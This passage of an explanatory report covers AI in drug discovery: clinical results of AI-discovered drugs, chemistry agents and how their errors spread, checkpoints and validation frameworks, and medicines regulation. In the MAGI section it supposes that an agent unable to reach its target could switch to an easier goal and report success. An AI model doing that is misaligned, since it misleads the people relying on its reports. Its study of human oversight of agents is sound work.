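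Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, is closer to approval than either of these drugs. The biotech company Nimbus started with a protein already known as a drug target, then used physics simulations and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. In two phase 3 trials, about 70% of patients taking the pill had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. Takeda, which now owns the drug, expects an FDA decision in early 2027. Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, has said "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use". Approval would support using computers to choose molecules, but it would provide little evidence about whether AI can choose targets.

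That difference matters because a well-designed molecule cannot make up for a bad target. Mike Nally, who runs Generate:Biomedicines, makes this point in BioSpace's *AI Is Accelerating Biopharma Innovation But Not Erasing a Human’s Touch*, even though the company uses AI to develop drugs. Matt Truppo of Sanofi adds that AI can now supply more options than a company can pursue and help rank them. People contribute knowledge of patients' needs, competing drugs, likely prices and how patients would take the medicine. Sanofi also has AI write early drafts of its clinical study reports, which people then edit, and says this cuts the time needed by about 40%.

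*AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) describes a phase 3 cancer trial by Moderna and Merck in which AI picks targets in each patient's tumour. Primack and Rychlewski regard this more as choosing treatment for individuals than as developing drugs. Insilico's managers could spend weeks debating a single target, TNIK, but a team that has to approve a new set of targets for every patient has much less time for each.

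People have also stopped several AI programmes, for different reasons:

- Recursion dropped REC-994 after studies found limited efficacy, and BenevolentAI cut staff after its lead drug failed, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*.
- Exscientia ended work on a cancer drug after a competitor's data suggested that the approach had limited effect, the same review notes.
- Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS, which AI had identified, did not get past an early trial, as Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports.
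- DSP-1181, an early AI-designed compound, went no further than phase 1 despite a good safety profile. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* points out that such decisions can reflect competition or business strategy as well as efficacy.

Exscientia's managers used outside information that a model trained on the company's own experiments would have lacked. Stopping may have saved a lot of money, but it also gave up the chance to learn whether their molecule would have done better than the competitor's.

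### The clinical record so far

As of November 2026, no drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The most widely cited count of trial results comes from Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), who searched the pipelines of more than 100 AI-focused biotech companies and found 75 compounds that had entered human trials since 2015. According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, they found that 21 of the 24 compounds that had completed phase 1 succeeded, as did 4 of the 10 that had completed phase 2.

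About 87% of AI-discovered drugs succeeded in phase 1, but with only 24 compounds, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 97%. Their success rate therefore looks higher than the historical 40% to 65% given in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, but it might be no higher than the FDA's figure of about 70% for all drugs that move on from phase 1. The phase 2 result is close to the usual rate of 33% to 40%, but with only ten compounds, the true rate could be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

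The pattern may arise because AI designs good molecules but does not yet choose better targets. Success in phase 1 depends mainly on the molecule, while success in phase 2 also depends on the target. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* gives this explanation but warns that the sample is small and not random.

*Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports another explanation from Bender and colleagues, who object that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are already less likely. If they are right, some of the credit for the phase 1 success belongs to the people who chose familiar targets. Both explanations may be partly true, and the success rates alone cannot show how much each contributes.

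A 2026 article in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, also led by Andreas Bender, calls AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". Its co-author David Shaywitz explains in Timmerman Report's *AI in Drug R&D* (2026) that when the team modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success at each stage of development, better success in clinical trials, especially phase 2, had the largest effect. Yet much AI work goes into the early search for molecules, where data are plentiful and feedback is quick. AI has therefore taken over the most decisions at a stage where better decisions add relatively little to the final success rate.

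### Why the record cannot say who earned the results

The placebo group in the rentosertib trial shows what would have happened to patients without the drug, but there is no similar comparison to show what Insilico would have developed without AI, or what its AI would have developed without Insilico's scientists. Whether phase 3 succeeds or fails, it would be hard to tell how much of the result was due to the software that ranked TNIK first, the people who limited the search to kinases, the chemists who helped fix the early compounds, or luck.

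To measure augmentation, a company would have to run comparable programmes with and without AI. To measure synergy, it would also need programmes in which AI made the choices alone. If AI raised the phase 2 success rate from 33% to 43%, a valuable improvement, researchers would need about 370 programmes in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Jayatunga and colleagues found ten phase 2 results for AI drugs in total. Researchers could instead compare today's AI drugs with historical averages, but AI companies may also differ from older firms in the diseases they choose, the money they have and how soon they abandon a weak drug, all of which could affect success rates.

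Companies also influence which results outsiders can count. Suppose 20 programmes finish phase 2 and 8 succeed. If companies announce every success but only half of the failures, the publicly reported success rate is 8 out of 14, or 57%, instead of 40%. Tian Zhenglong of Shanghai Pharmaceuticals' central research institute told the Shanghai forum that companies are especially unwilling to share data on failures. The label "AI-discovered" can also mean several things. Jayatunga and colleagues counted new molecules, existing drugs with new uses, and compounds aimed at targets that AI had found, so their total mixes programmes in which AI made different decisions.

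Companies could fix part of this with little extra work. They already register clinical trials before the results are known, and could record at the same time which choices AI made, which options people rejected and why. That would make it harder to credit AI with a success afterwards or to leave out its role in a failure. Real comparisons are more practical in early discovery, as shown by the project that tested chemists' picks against a computer's top scorers. A company could do the same with targets by having biologists and software each nominate some, then testing them all in the same experiments without telling the laboratory who picked which.

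## How much can AI agents do in research without a person's approval?

At the companies described so far, people decide what happens after each computer-assisted step, but AI agents can run many such steps in a row. When the work is done entirely on computers, an agent can already run several rounds of molecular design, with people setting the goal beforehand and judging the molecules afterwards. People still do much more in physical laboratories, where they choose which ideas to test, correct the plans and repeat important results by hand.

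### How a chemistry agent works

A chemistry agent is a language model with access to scientific software. *Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a controller that breaks a goal into actions, calls tools, reads the results and revises its plan. If a chemist asks for a more soluble version of a molecule, for example, the agent looks up the structure, generates variants, uses one program to predict the solubility of each, drops the worst and uses another program to work out how to make the rest. The result of each call is added to the model's context, the text it uses to choose its next action, and no one has to approve any step before the agent submits its answer.

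Agents usually pass molecules between programs as lines of text, in which letters stand for atoms and digits mark where a ring closes. If an agent leaves a ring unclosed, the next program cannot read the line, and the work stops until the agent repairs it. But every later program will accept a valid line, even if it describes a slightly different molecule than the one intended.

Agents also get stuck. *Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent that had to look up a compound's database number, use it to find the formula, and then calculate the percentage of one element. It found a number but kept calling lookup tools and never reached the calculation. Some agents recover without help. In *MADDIE* (2026), a drug-design agent could not find the files from an earlier step and repeated its evaluation more than ten times before generating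 the molecules again and carrying on. A person might have spotted the missing files sooner, but the delay only wasted computing time.

Li and colleagues grade these AI agents by the largest feedback loop they can reliably complete without a person. Level 1 agents assist or follow a fixed workflow. Level 2 agents revise their designs based on computed results, and level 3 agents revise them based on the results of physical experiments. A level 4 agent would set the research agenda.

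### How an early error spreads

*An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, September 2026) describes a chemistry agent that had to answer a routine question about whether a particular molecule had a known hepatobiliary side effect, meaning one that affects the liver, gallbladder or bile ducts. The agent made a small error and kept going. For example, an agent could record that a molecule does not harm the liver when it does, then rank the molecule by potency, plan its synthesis and draft a case for testing it. The later steps might all be done correctly, so a reviewer who checked only those steps would find nothing wrong.

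AI agents fail more often because they give a tool the wrong input than because they choose the wrong tool. On one benchmark in *DrugCoding* (2026), three general-purpose agents each failed between 1,040 and 1,290 evaluations. Each chose the wrong tool in only 60 to 63 of those. In 573 to 611, the agent called the right tools in the right order but gave them a wrong input, often the wrong molecule. An agent built specifically for drug discovery failed only 232 times, but wrong inputs still caused more than half of its failures.

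An agent's review of its own work can miss such errors because the results look sensible. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that was comparing two weather-forecasting systems and had to report the error figures for each. It fixed only half of a faulty error formula, which inflated the figures for both systems. The ratio between them stayed correct, so the better system still came out ahead and the agent's self-review did not catch the mistake.

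Doubts also get lost between steps. *LProp* (2026) points out that if a step passes on its result without its uncertainty, later steps may treat a tentative judgment as reliable. A confidence score only partly solves this, because it doesn't show which alternatives were still open. For example, a 70% score for "binds the target" doesn't show whether the other 30% means weaker binding or no binding at all.

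Correcting a data source may not undo an agent's decisions once it has used a wrong value. Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool State to Scientific Action*, studied an agent that decided which compounds to test for blocking hERG, a channel in heart cells whose blockage can cause dangerous heart rhythms. Small numerical faults in the predicted scores changed 39 of its testing decisions. Replacing the faulty file after the agent had read it reversed none of these changes, but returning the agent to its state before the reading and supplying certified scores reversed all 39. The shortlist contained the same number of compounds labelled as blockers with or without the faults, so a manager who checked only that number would have missed the problem.

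Most small faults probably do no such damage. In a separate literature-checking task, Yi and colleagues also looked at cases they had not selected for altered search results. In those cases, faulty values changed the agent's choices no more than rerunning the agent did.

### Ten steps at 95% reliability

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mozi*, warn that errors in a long research process accumulate multiplicatively. If each step goes wrong with probability *e*, and a checkpoint (a point where work stops until a person or a test has cleared it) catches and repairs a share *c* of the errors, then:

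*chance that all n steps are right = (1 − e × (1 − c))ⁿ*

For ten steps that are each 95% reliable, this gives:

| Checkpoints | Chance that all ten steps are right |
|---|---|
| None | 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% |
| On five of the ten steps, catching 80% of errors | 0.95⁵ × 0.99⁵ ≈ 74% |
| On every step, catching 50% of errors | 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 78% |
| On every step, catching 80% of errors | 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% |

The calculation assumes that every step must be right, which is too strict for much of drug discovery. One bad molecule in a shortlist of five does little harm, although a wrong target invalidates all the work that follows.

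It also assumes that steps fail independently, although the cases above show one error leading to others. Those later errors don't lower the 60% figure, because a run fails at its first error. The figure requires only that each step be 95% reliable when every earlier step is right. If the 95% is an average over easy and hard projects, errors will cluster in the hard ones and more than 60% of runs will be free of errors.

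The weakest assumption is that the checkpoint catches 80% of errors and adds none. A language model that reviews its own work may do much worse, since *SureRoute* (2026) cites research finding that self-correction without outside feedback often failed to help and sometimes made results worse. If the checkpoint is a person, the share of errors caught depends on how well people notice rare errors. Checkpoints also raise false alarms. One that wrongly stopped 5% of good steps would interrupt about 40% of error-free runs.

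In this calculation, a better model can replace checkpoints. Raising the reliability of each step from 95% to 99% also means that 90% of ten-step runs have no errors, with nobody checking. But firms tend to give better models longer tasks, and even at 99% reliability per step, only 37% of 100-step runs have no errors.

### What makes a useful checkpoint?

Passing the easiest check, that the software ran without an error message, is weak evidence that an agent's result is correct. In *Crucible*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 14 language models 1,078 chemistry tasks and 75 specialised tools, covering the whole cycle of designing, making, testing and analysing molecules. The best model scored 0.545 out of 1. In the 9,587 failed answers they analysed, from 1,005 of the tasks, agents often submitted chemically invalid results even though their tools had run successfully. For example, a quantum-chemistry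 program can return a plausible energy for a molecule when the agent has given it the wrong electron spins. Some agents also ignored the results of their own checks.

These scores probably understate what agents can do now. The 14 models tested include none from Anthropic and only smaller open models from OpenAI and Google. The grading is also strict in places. In synthesis planning, one of the two hardest areas, an agent succeeds only if its ten proposals include the route in the original patent, so a different route that would work in the laboratory counts as a failure.

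Mozi tests the output of each stage of drug discovery before the next begins, and leaves the decision to a scientist when uncertainty is high, because an early error can ruin later work. Cao and colleagues give the example of an agent that picks a version of a protein with no role in the disease. Everything it then computes about that protein is worthless, and may take hours of computing time. A firm that copies this design should set the points for a scientist's decision in advance where it can, because an agent that has made an unnoticed error may report no uncertainty.

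Mozi also limits what each agent can do. A supervising agent makes a short plan and hands the steps to worker agents with different tools, so a worker that searches the literature cannot start a compute-intensive simulation. The software removes forbidden tools from the worker's list, which is safer than telling the worker not to use them. The supervisor's review is weaker because the same agent is prompted to assess its own progress.

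Cao and colleagues claim that Mozi can "completely mitigate error accumulation", and report that it coordinated tools more accurately than other systems on a benchmark. That result cannot support so strong a claim. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) uses a more direct method, inserting a wrong but valid input and comparing the outcome with a clean run of the same task. A firm could run this test with and without each checkpoint to replace the assumed 80% with a measured figure.

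In *VITAL*, Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026) propose a broader way to validate agents, which means showing with evidence that they are fit for a particular use. The researchers come from AstraZeneca, the chip maker NVIDIA, the research-services company IQVIA and the University of California, Irvine. They reviewed 113 sources and interviewed 18 specialists. A company following their framework first defines the agent's use and its risk, then sets basic controls, tests the agent's behaviour, and keeps evidence of each step for auditors.

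Tests should cover the whole path the agent took, including its searches, tool calls and hand-offs. Burugupalli and colleagues show why with the example of choosing hospitals for a clinical trial. One component reads the trial's requirements, and another retrieves data on past recruitment. If the hand-off leaves out whether each hospital has room for the trial now, the final ranking is misleading even though both components worked correctly.

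VITAL grades an agent's risk on ten levels, according to what the agent could do if its controls failed. An agent that normally drafts emails but holds a password to the trial database therefore ranks higher than its daily work would suggest. Adding a human reviewer does not lower this initial grade, because review counts as a control, and the company has to test it like any other. This requirement partly answers Green's complaint that organisations rely on human oversight without evidence that it works. Burugupalli and colleagues applied the framework to four kinds of trial planning and analysis, but they have not yet shown that different assessors would give the same agent the same grade.

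### Nine drug projects, replayed

In *From Benchmark to Bench*, Llompart, Guner and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test on real drug projects. They built an agent called MAGI, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its controller, and had it replay nine projects: four from GSK, four from Sanofi and one from AstraZeneca. All were in lead optimisation, the stage in which chemists turn a promising molecule into one fit for development.

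The researchers gave MAGI one starting molecule and four related molecules with measurements from each project, and withheld the other compounds that the company's chemists had made. Over five rounds, the agent generated molecules, scored them with prediction software and chose about five to carry forward. In one setup, the language model wrote the molecules itself, and in the other, the agent ran REINVENT 4, an established design program that searches far more structures.

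| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| The project, the main property to improve and the fixed pass-or-fail limits | People, before the first round; the agent could not change them |
| Secondary goals, their weights and the search settings | The agent, which had to record every change |
| Which molecules to carry into the next round | The agent |
| How to recover from a failed job | The agent; a recovery counted as autonomous only if nobody intervened |
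| How good the proposals were | Prediction software, with a separate blinded test by four chemists |

Control over the weights is a real power. MAGI converts each predicted property into a number from 0 to 1 and combines them in a weighted geometric mean:

*overall score = (d₁^w₁ × d₂^w₂ × …)^(1 / (w₁ + w₂ + …))*

With equal weights, a molecule that scores 0.9 for potency and 0.1 for solubility gets 0.3 overall, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.5. A zero for either property makes the overall score zero. If solubility had three times the weight of potency, the same molecule would get about 0.17. An agent that raises the weight on solubility because its molecules keep failing on that property therefore changes which molecules it will select.

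MAGI reached the goal in six of the nine projects: three from GSK, two from Sanofi and the one from AstraZeneca. On the Sanofi projects, the language model met the goal more often than REINVENT. It matched the quality the original chemists had reached but did not surpass it. REINVENT explored more varied molecules but needed four to nine times as many operations from the agent.

Success depended mainly on the prediction software. In one of the failed Sanofi projects, on the blood-pressure enzyme renin, the model's predictions for the withheld compounds correlated only weakly with the measurements. In one GSK project, the solubility target was outside the range of the model's training data, so MAGI substituted a related measure of solubility, and its proposals improved. The project still counted as a failure because people had fixed the main property in advance. Without that rule, an agent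 that cannot reach its target could switch to an easier one and report success.

*A Modular Agentic Framework for Synthetically Constrained Multi-Objective Hit-to-Lead Optimization* (2026) reports a similar limit. Its agent started from an early blocker of the enzyme METTL3 and found a version that software predicted to be about 95 times as potent. Unlike the agent, the chemists on the original project could learn from laboratory tests as they went, and they had reached a compound roughly ten times as potent as the agent's.

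Nobody made MAGI's molecules either, so its six successes are predictions. In a test of 28 questions, the four chemists could not tell its proposals from the withheld compounds, but a test that small could easily miss a difference. They found the agent's reasoning plausible but incomplete. Llompart and colleagues ran each condition only once and did not compare the agent with a version that had fixed goals, so it is unknown how much the agent's revisions helped, if at all.

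Some of the published compounds may also have been in the language model's training data. That is less likely for the AstraZeneca project, which is confidential. MAGI succeeded there, but the goal involved logD, a measure of how readily a molecule moves from water into fat, and the software predicted logD well. On Li and colleagues' ladder, MAGI would be a capable level 2 agent because it adapts to computed results but does no laboratory work.

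### A laboratory that almost runs itself

*AutoLabs* describes a self-driving laboratory as one that would cover the entire experimental cycle, from forming a hypothesis to robotic execution and analysis. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes a system that comes close. OpenAI connected its model GPT-5.4 to Maria, an AI that runs a high-throughput laboratory at Molecule.one, and asked the system to improve one of several important reactions.

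The system generated and ranked thousands of proposals. One was to add a mild oxidant called TEMPO to Chan–Lam coupling, a reaction that joins carbon to nitrogen but works poorly with a group of molecules common in medicines. Maria ran 10,080 reactions in two cycles. Average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%, and the share of reactions yielding more than 30% rose from 15.6% to 37.5%. After the first cycle, the system proposed follow-up experiments, which showed that a much cheaper compound related to TEMPO worked almost as well.

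People still had plenty to do during the three months of the project:

- Scientists wrote the prompts that steered the model and graded its proposals.
- Chemists read the top-ranked proposals and chose four to test.
- They corrected the experimental plans and helped prepare reagents and supplies.
- They repeated 14 of the reactions by hand at a larger scale. Eleven gave higher yields with TEMPO, eight of them more than double.

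The largest correction was to remove the solvent DMSO, which chemists feared would react with the stronger oxidants used for comparison. If they were right, keeping it would have made the comparison unfair to those oxidants and might have made TEMPO look better than it was. Maria would then have repeated the flaw across many reactions. A chemist's brief review before the run may have been more useful than any amount of checking afterwards.

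Two of the other three proposals worked. That is a good record, but the laboratory tested only proposals that chemists had picked. A random sample of the system's top-ranked ideas might have done as well, or much worse. OpenAI was also reporting on its own model. Four outside experts had reviewed the work, but no independent laboratory had yet reproduced it.

### Can a model choose the experiments?

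People chose what to test in that laboratory. Evidence from AI research suggests that people may not stay better than AI at choosing experiments, which would weaken the case for leaving only execution to machines. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) set eight open-ended AI research tasks and measured how well models and human experts designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results. They measured efficiency, so a researcher who reaches an expert's score with half the computing time for experiments counts as twice as good.

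The standard for each task was the best attempt by a human expert, with 24 experts recruited in total and at least two for each task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments for a fixed coding agent to run, and was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. A year at the newer pace would mean a 16-fold gain, though the 95% interval for the doubling time, 1.7 to 5 months, gives a range from about 5-fold to more than 130-fold.

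Jaffe and Sherburn gave everyone the research problem, so the result does not cover choosing which problems are worth solving. It also does not establish the same skill in a wet laboratory, where researchers work with chemicals and living cells. Both settings require a researcher to choose informative experiments on a limited budget, which is a reason to expect some of the ability to carry over.

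Direct evidence is mixed. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) compared language models with a standard statistical method for choosing the next batch of biochemical experiments. The models' background knowledge sometimes helped a lot and sometimes did harm, and no model beat the average statistical method overall. The models overreacted to weak signals and avoided the regions where they could have learned the most. Giving them a tool that estimated uncertainty only partly fixed these problems. A drug company should therefore compare an agent with a statistical program as well as with its chemists.

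An experiment at Stanford was more favourable to AI. The geneticist Gary Peltz asked Google's Co-Scientist system for three existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, and picked two more himself because they were prominent in the research literature. He tested all five on living human liver cells, and Google DeepMind (2026) reports that the AI's picks did better than his, which showed no benefit. The test covered only five drugs in one laboratory, so it is limited evidence, and prominence in the literature is a modest standard for a human expert's choices.

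Wet laboratories also differ from AI research in ways that a better model would not change. A computer experiment leaves a complete record, and a researcher can usually repeat it at will. Chemical reactions take hours or days, vary from run to run, and can behave differently in a tiny well than in a flask, which is why OpenAI's chemists repeated their reactions by hand. *SureRoute* notes that a synthesis route that cannot work uses up laboratory resources before anyone discovers the problem. Yi and colleagues could undo 39 bad decisions by returning an agent to an earlier state, but a laboratory cannot recover a sample it has used up. Approval is therefore most useful just before an agent's plan becomes a physical experiment.

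## What must a person do under medicines rules and AI law?

A drug company is largely free to decide whether a person approves an AI agent's next experiment. It has much less freedom when making medicines for sale, because US and EU manufacturing rules already require people to approve procedures, records and batches. The EU's AI Act is also binding law, but its main human oversight duties start to apply only in December 2027. The EU's rules for AI in medicines factories are still a draft, and the AI principles that US and EU medicines regulators published in January 2026 are voluntary.

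### A manufacturer that relied on AI agents

Older rules can cover AI without mentioning it. For example, the FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) is a warning letter, dated 2 April, to a Michigan maker of homeopathic products. The firm had told inspectors that it used AI agents to help comply with FDA regulations. The agents had written its product specifications, its procedures and its master production or control records, which set out how staff must make and check each batch.

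The inspectors also found that Purolea had sold drugs without process validation, which shows that a manufacturing process reliably yields a product that meets its specification. The firm replied that it had not known about this legal requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it.

The FDA cited two binding regulations. Under 21 CFR 211.22, a manufacturer's quality control unit must approve or reject the procedures and specifications that affect a drug's quality, so the FDA treated the firm's failure to review the AI's documents as a violation. Under 21 CFR 211.100, which covers production and process controls, the firm should have validated its process before selling anything.

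Purolea had already stopped making drugs. If it starts again and uses AI for this kind of work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". The FDA did not forbid AI agents or specify how thorough the review must be.

Review alone might not have prevented the validation failure. A reviewer can correct a wrong temperature in a procedure, but would notice that validation was missing only if they already knew the law requires it. The FDA also told the firm that it should hire a qualified consultant, which addresses that lack of knowledge more directly than another sign-off would.

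The Purolea case is weak evidence of how AI would perform in a competent factory. Inspectors found insects, filth and leaves in the building. Purolea had not tested its ingredients adequately, and it had released products without testing them for harmful microbes or reviewing their batch records. It also sold unapproved products for shingles and genital herpes. These violations would probably have brought a warning letter even if the firm had never used AI.

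The FDA uses a warning letter to notify one firm that it believes the firm has broken existing law. The letter does not make new law either, but other manufacturers can take it as a good indication of how inspectors will treat AI-written documents that nobody has checked.

### The EU's draft rules for AI in medicines factories

European regulators have drafted rules specifically for AI. The draft is *Annex 22* from the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of medicines inspectorates. Inspectors working with the European Medicines Agency (EMA) prepared it in cooperation with PIC/S, according to the European Commission's *Stakeholders consultation EudraLex Volume 4*. It would join the EU's good manufacturing practice (GMP) guidelines, which inspectors use to judge whether a factory complies with the law.

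A public consultation in 2025 drew about 1,300 comments, and EMA expected to have a final document by the end of 2026. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* confirmed that the annex was still a draft on 4 November, and no final text appears to have come out by early December. The software vendor Scilife notes that regulators have not announced when it would take effect. Until they adopt new texts, a 2011 annex on computerised systems still applies.

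The draft covers models that have learned from data and that directly affect patient safety, product quality or the integrity of data. Such a model must stop learning before the factory uses it, and it must always give the same output for the same input. If a factory wanted a model to check filled vials for defects, seven clauses would give people work to do:

| Clause | What people would have to do | Example |
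|---|---|---|
| 3.1 Intended use | An expert in the process takes responsibility for an adequate description of the model's task, inputs and limits | List the vial sizes, liquids, lighting and defects that the camera will meet, including rare ones |
| 3.3 Human in the loop | If the model advises a person and the firm has tested it less, define that person's responsibility and monitor their training and consistency | Check regularly how many known defects each inspector catches |
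| 4.2 Acceptance criteria | An expert in the process defines the results that the model must reach | Set one pass mark for glass fragments and another for cracks |
| 4.3 No decrease | Measure the process that the model will replace, and set criteria at least as high | Find out what share of defects inspectors catch now |
| 8.2 Feature justification | Review what the model based its decisions on before approving the test results | Confirm that it reacts to glass and not to reflections |
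| 9.2 Threshold | Set a suitable threshold, and consider having the model answer "undecided" when its confidence is very low | Send doubtful vials to an inspector |
| 10.5 Human review | Keep records when a person decides with input from a less-tested model; possibly check every output | Log what the model recommended and what the inspector decided |

The firm would have to approve the description and the pass marks before it tests the model. As with the fixed goals in the MAGI experiment, this stops a team from lowering the standard after a disappointing result.

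The threshold in clause 9.2 could serve as a confidence threshold, so that a case goes to a person when the model's confidence falls below it. The text does not specify who should settle the undecided cases, though an inspector is the obvious choice. A confidence threshold cannot catch a defective vial that the model confidently passes.

Clause 4.3 has a gap when the model only advises an inspector. It compares the model with the old process, but patients depend on how well the inspector does with the model's advice. A factory could approve a model based on the model's score alone and get a worse result once inspectors started to overrule it, as happened with the fake hotel reviews.

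### Less testing in exchange for monitored review

Clauses 3.3 and 10.5 together allow a manufacturer to test a model less if a person makes the decision, as the compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari explains in Pharmaceutical Online. The manufacturer must then monitor that person "like any other manual process" and keep records. Depending on the risk and on how much the model has been tested, the person may have to check every output.

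The trade is attractive because thorough testing is expensive. Suppose inspectors catch 92% of defective vials and a new model really catches 95%. To have an 80% chance of showing with 95% confidence that the model exceeds 92%, the firm would have to test it on about 440 defective vials. If one vial in a thousand is defective, finding that many would take about 440,000 vials, unless the firm made defective ones on purpose. PIC/S also wants enough test data for each subgroup, such as each type of defect, so the total could be several times larger.

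Monitoring people takes the same kind of evidence. To learn whether an inspector still catches 92% of defects, the firm has to mix known defects into the inspector's work. It must do this repeatedly for every inspector, because people's attention varies from day to day, whereas a fixed model does not change. The trade may therefore save little where errors are rare, and it also depends on whether people can notice rare errors at all. It makes more sense where a person can quickly compare each output with an independent measurement.

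Bhandari thinks it is harder to show that a person reviews consistently than to test software, since most teams have much more practice at testing. He describes a client whose AI tool graded the risk of deviations, which are departures from a factory's approved procedures or expected results. The quality team approved every grade, and each one looked reasonable.

A periodic review then compared grades across sites and found that the model had graded every deviation at one site as medium or low. The model's training data came from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. The model gave lower grades to deviations described without words such as "sterile", so it had underrated some high-risk events. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site.

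This is one consultant's account of one client, but people who approve cases one at a time are likely to miss this kind of error. Clause 10.4 of the draft addresses it by requiring firms to check regularly that incoming data still match what they designed and tested the model for. Such a check could have identified the packaging site as unfamiliar without anyone noticing a wrong grade.

### Generative AI in critical work

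The draft excludes generative AI and large language models from critical uses, however much people review the output. Firms could use them in other GMP work if qualified staff took responsibility for making sure the output suited its purpose.

PIC/S bases the exclusion on its requirement for repeatable outputs. If the same input can produce different answers, a model that passes a test today may fail the same test tomorrow. However, engineers can remove much of the randomness from a language model, and a perfectly repeatable model can still repeat a mistake. A stronger argument is that testers can count wrong answers when a model only accepts or rejects vials, but they would find it much harder to score every way a page of free text could be wrong.

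People's duties depend heavily on which uses count as critical. Purolea's agents wrote specifications and production records, and the EU draft does not settle whether such writing is critical. If EU inspectors decided that it directly affects product quality, a manufacturer could not use a language model for it, even if an expert checked every line. The FDA would allow it once the quality unit cleared the text. If EU inspectors instead treated the text as a non-critical first draft, the EU and the FDA would require much the same of people.

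The EMA is reconsidering the exclusion. *Good manufacturing practice*, its page for a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, reports that consultation responses suggested support for allowing generative AI in medicines manufacturing. The agency asked experts whether guardrails, which are automatic controls that block or flag faulty output, could make this safe enough.

EMA asked what kind of human review firms would still need once guardrails were in place, and whether that review would be enough to ensure accuracy and accountability. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough, and how firms could keep guardrails effective when the underlying model changes. EMA had not announced a decision, so the final annex could keep the exclusion, narrow it or replace it with conditions.

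### Voluntary principles and draft guidance on evidence

The EMA and the FDA agreed on ten principles in January 2026, set out in the EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026). They cover AI that companies use to generate or analyse evidence about a medicine, from studies before human trials to manufacturing and monitoring after approval. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* describes them as principles that developers "can consider", so ignoring them does not in itself break the law.

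Most of the principles are general, such as using AI in line with ethical values and giving it a well-defined role. The eighth is more specific about people and calls for companies to assess "the complete system including human-AI interactions", with the effort depending on the risk.

Testing a model alone can give a very different result from testing it together with the staff who review its output. Suppose a model searches patients' reports for serious side effects and finds 90 out of 100. Staff wrongly dismiss 15 of those as false alarms and find 3 that the model missed. A test of the model alone would show 90%, but the company would catch only 78% of the serious cases.

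The eighth principle does not set a pass mark or require a separate test of the AI, so a company could follow it without learning that the AI alone would have caught more than a person working with it. EMA and the FDA present the principles as a foundation for later standards, which could add that comparison.

The FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) gives more practical detail on AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality for the agency's decisions. It appears to have remained a draft since January 2025, and even final FDA guidance normally describes the agency's current thinking without binding companies.

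The FDA proposes a seven-step process, summarised in *FDA Issues Draft Guidances for AI Use in Medical Devices* by the law firm Sterne Kessler. A company defines the question and the AI's role in answering it, then assesses the risk. It plans and carries out tests, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate for that role.

The risk depends on how much the AI's output counts relative to other evidence and how serious a wrong decision would be. If a model alone decided which trial participants could go home after a dose that might have a life-threatening side effect, the risk would be high on both counts. If a model measured how full each vial was and the factory also tested samples before release, the model would have less influence.

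A human decision-maker could reduce the AI's influence in the same way, but only by weighing other evidence. If an approver follows the AI every time, it has as much influence as it would under full automation. Under the stricter VITAL framework, adding a reviewer does not lower the initial risk grade.

Eglovitch (2026), in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*, reports that in July the FDA's drug centre added new guidance on AI-based systems in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations to its plans for the year. The guidance would cover software assurance, meaning how firms establish that software is fit for its use, but the centre does not have to publish it.

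### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act applies across industries and reserves its main oversight duties for "high-risk" systems. *Article 14*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Providers are the organisations that develop a system or sell it under their own name. Oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, as *Article 14 Human Oversight* sets out. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify them for the customer to carry out.

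As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- interrupt it safely.

A human on the loop can be enough to satisfy Article 14, which does not generally require a human in the loop. But when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

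Article 26 concerns deployers, the organisations that use a system. They must follow its instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*). Authority could matter most in practice. Even a well-trained employee who sees an error would not seem to meet the standard without the power to act on it.

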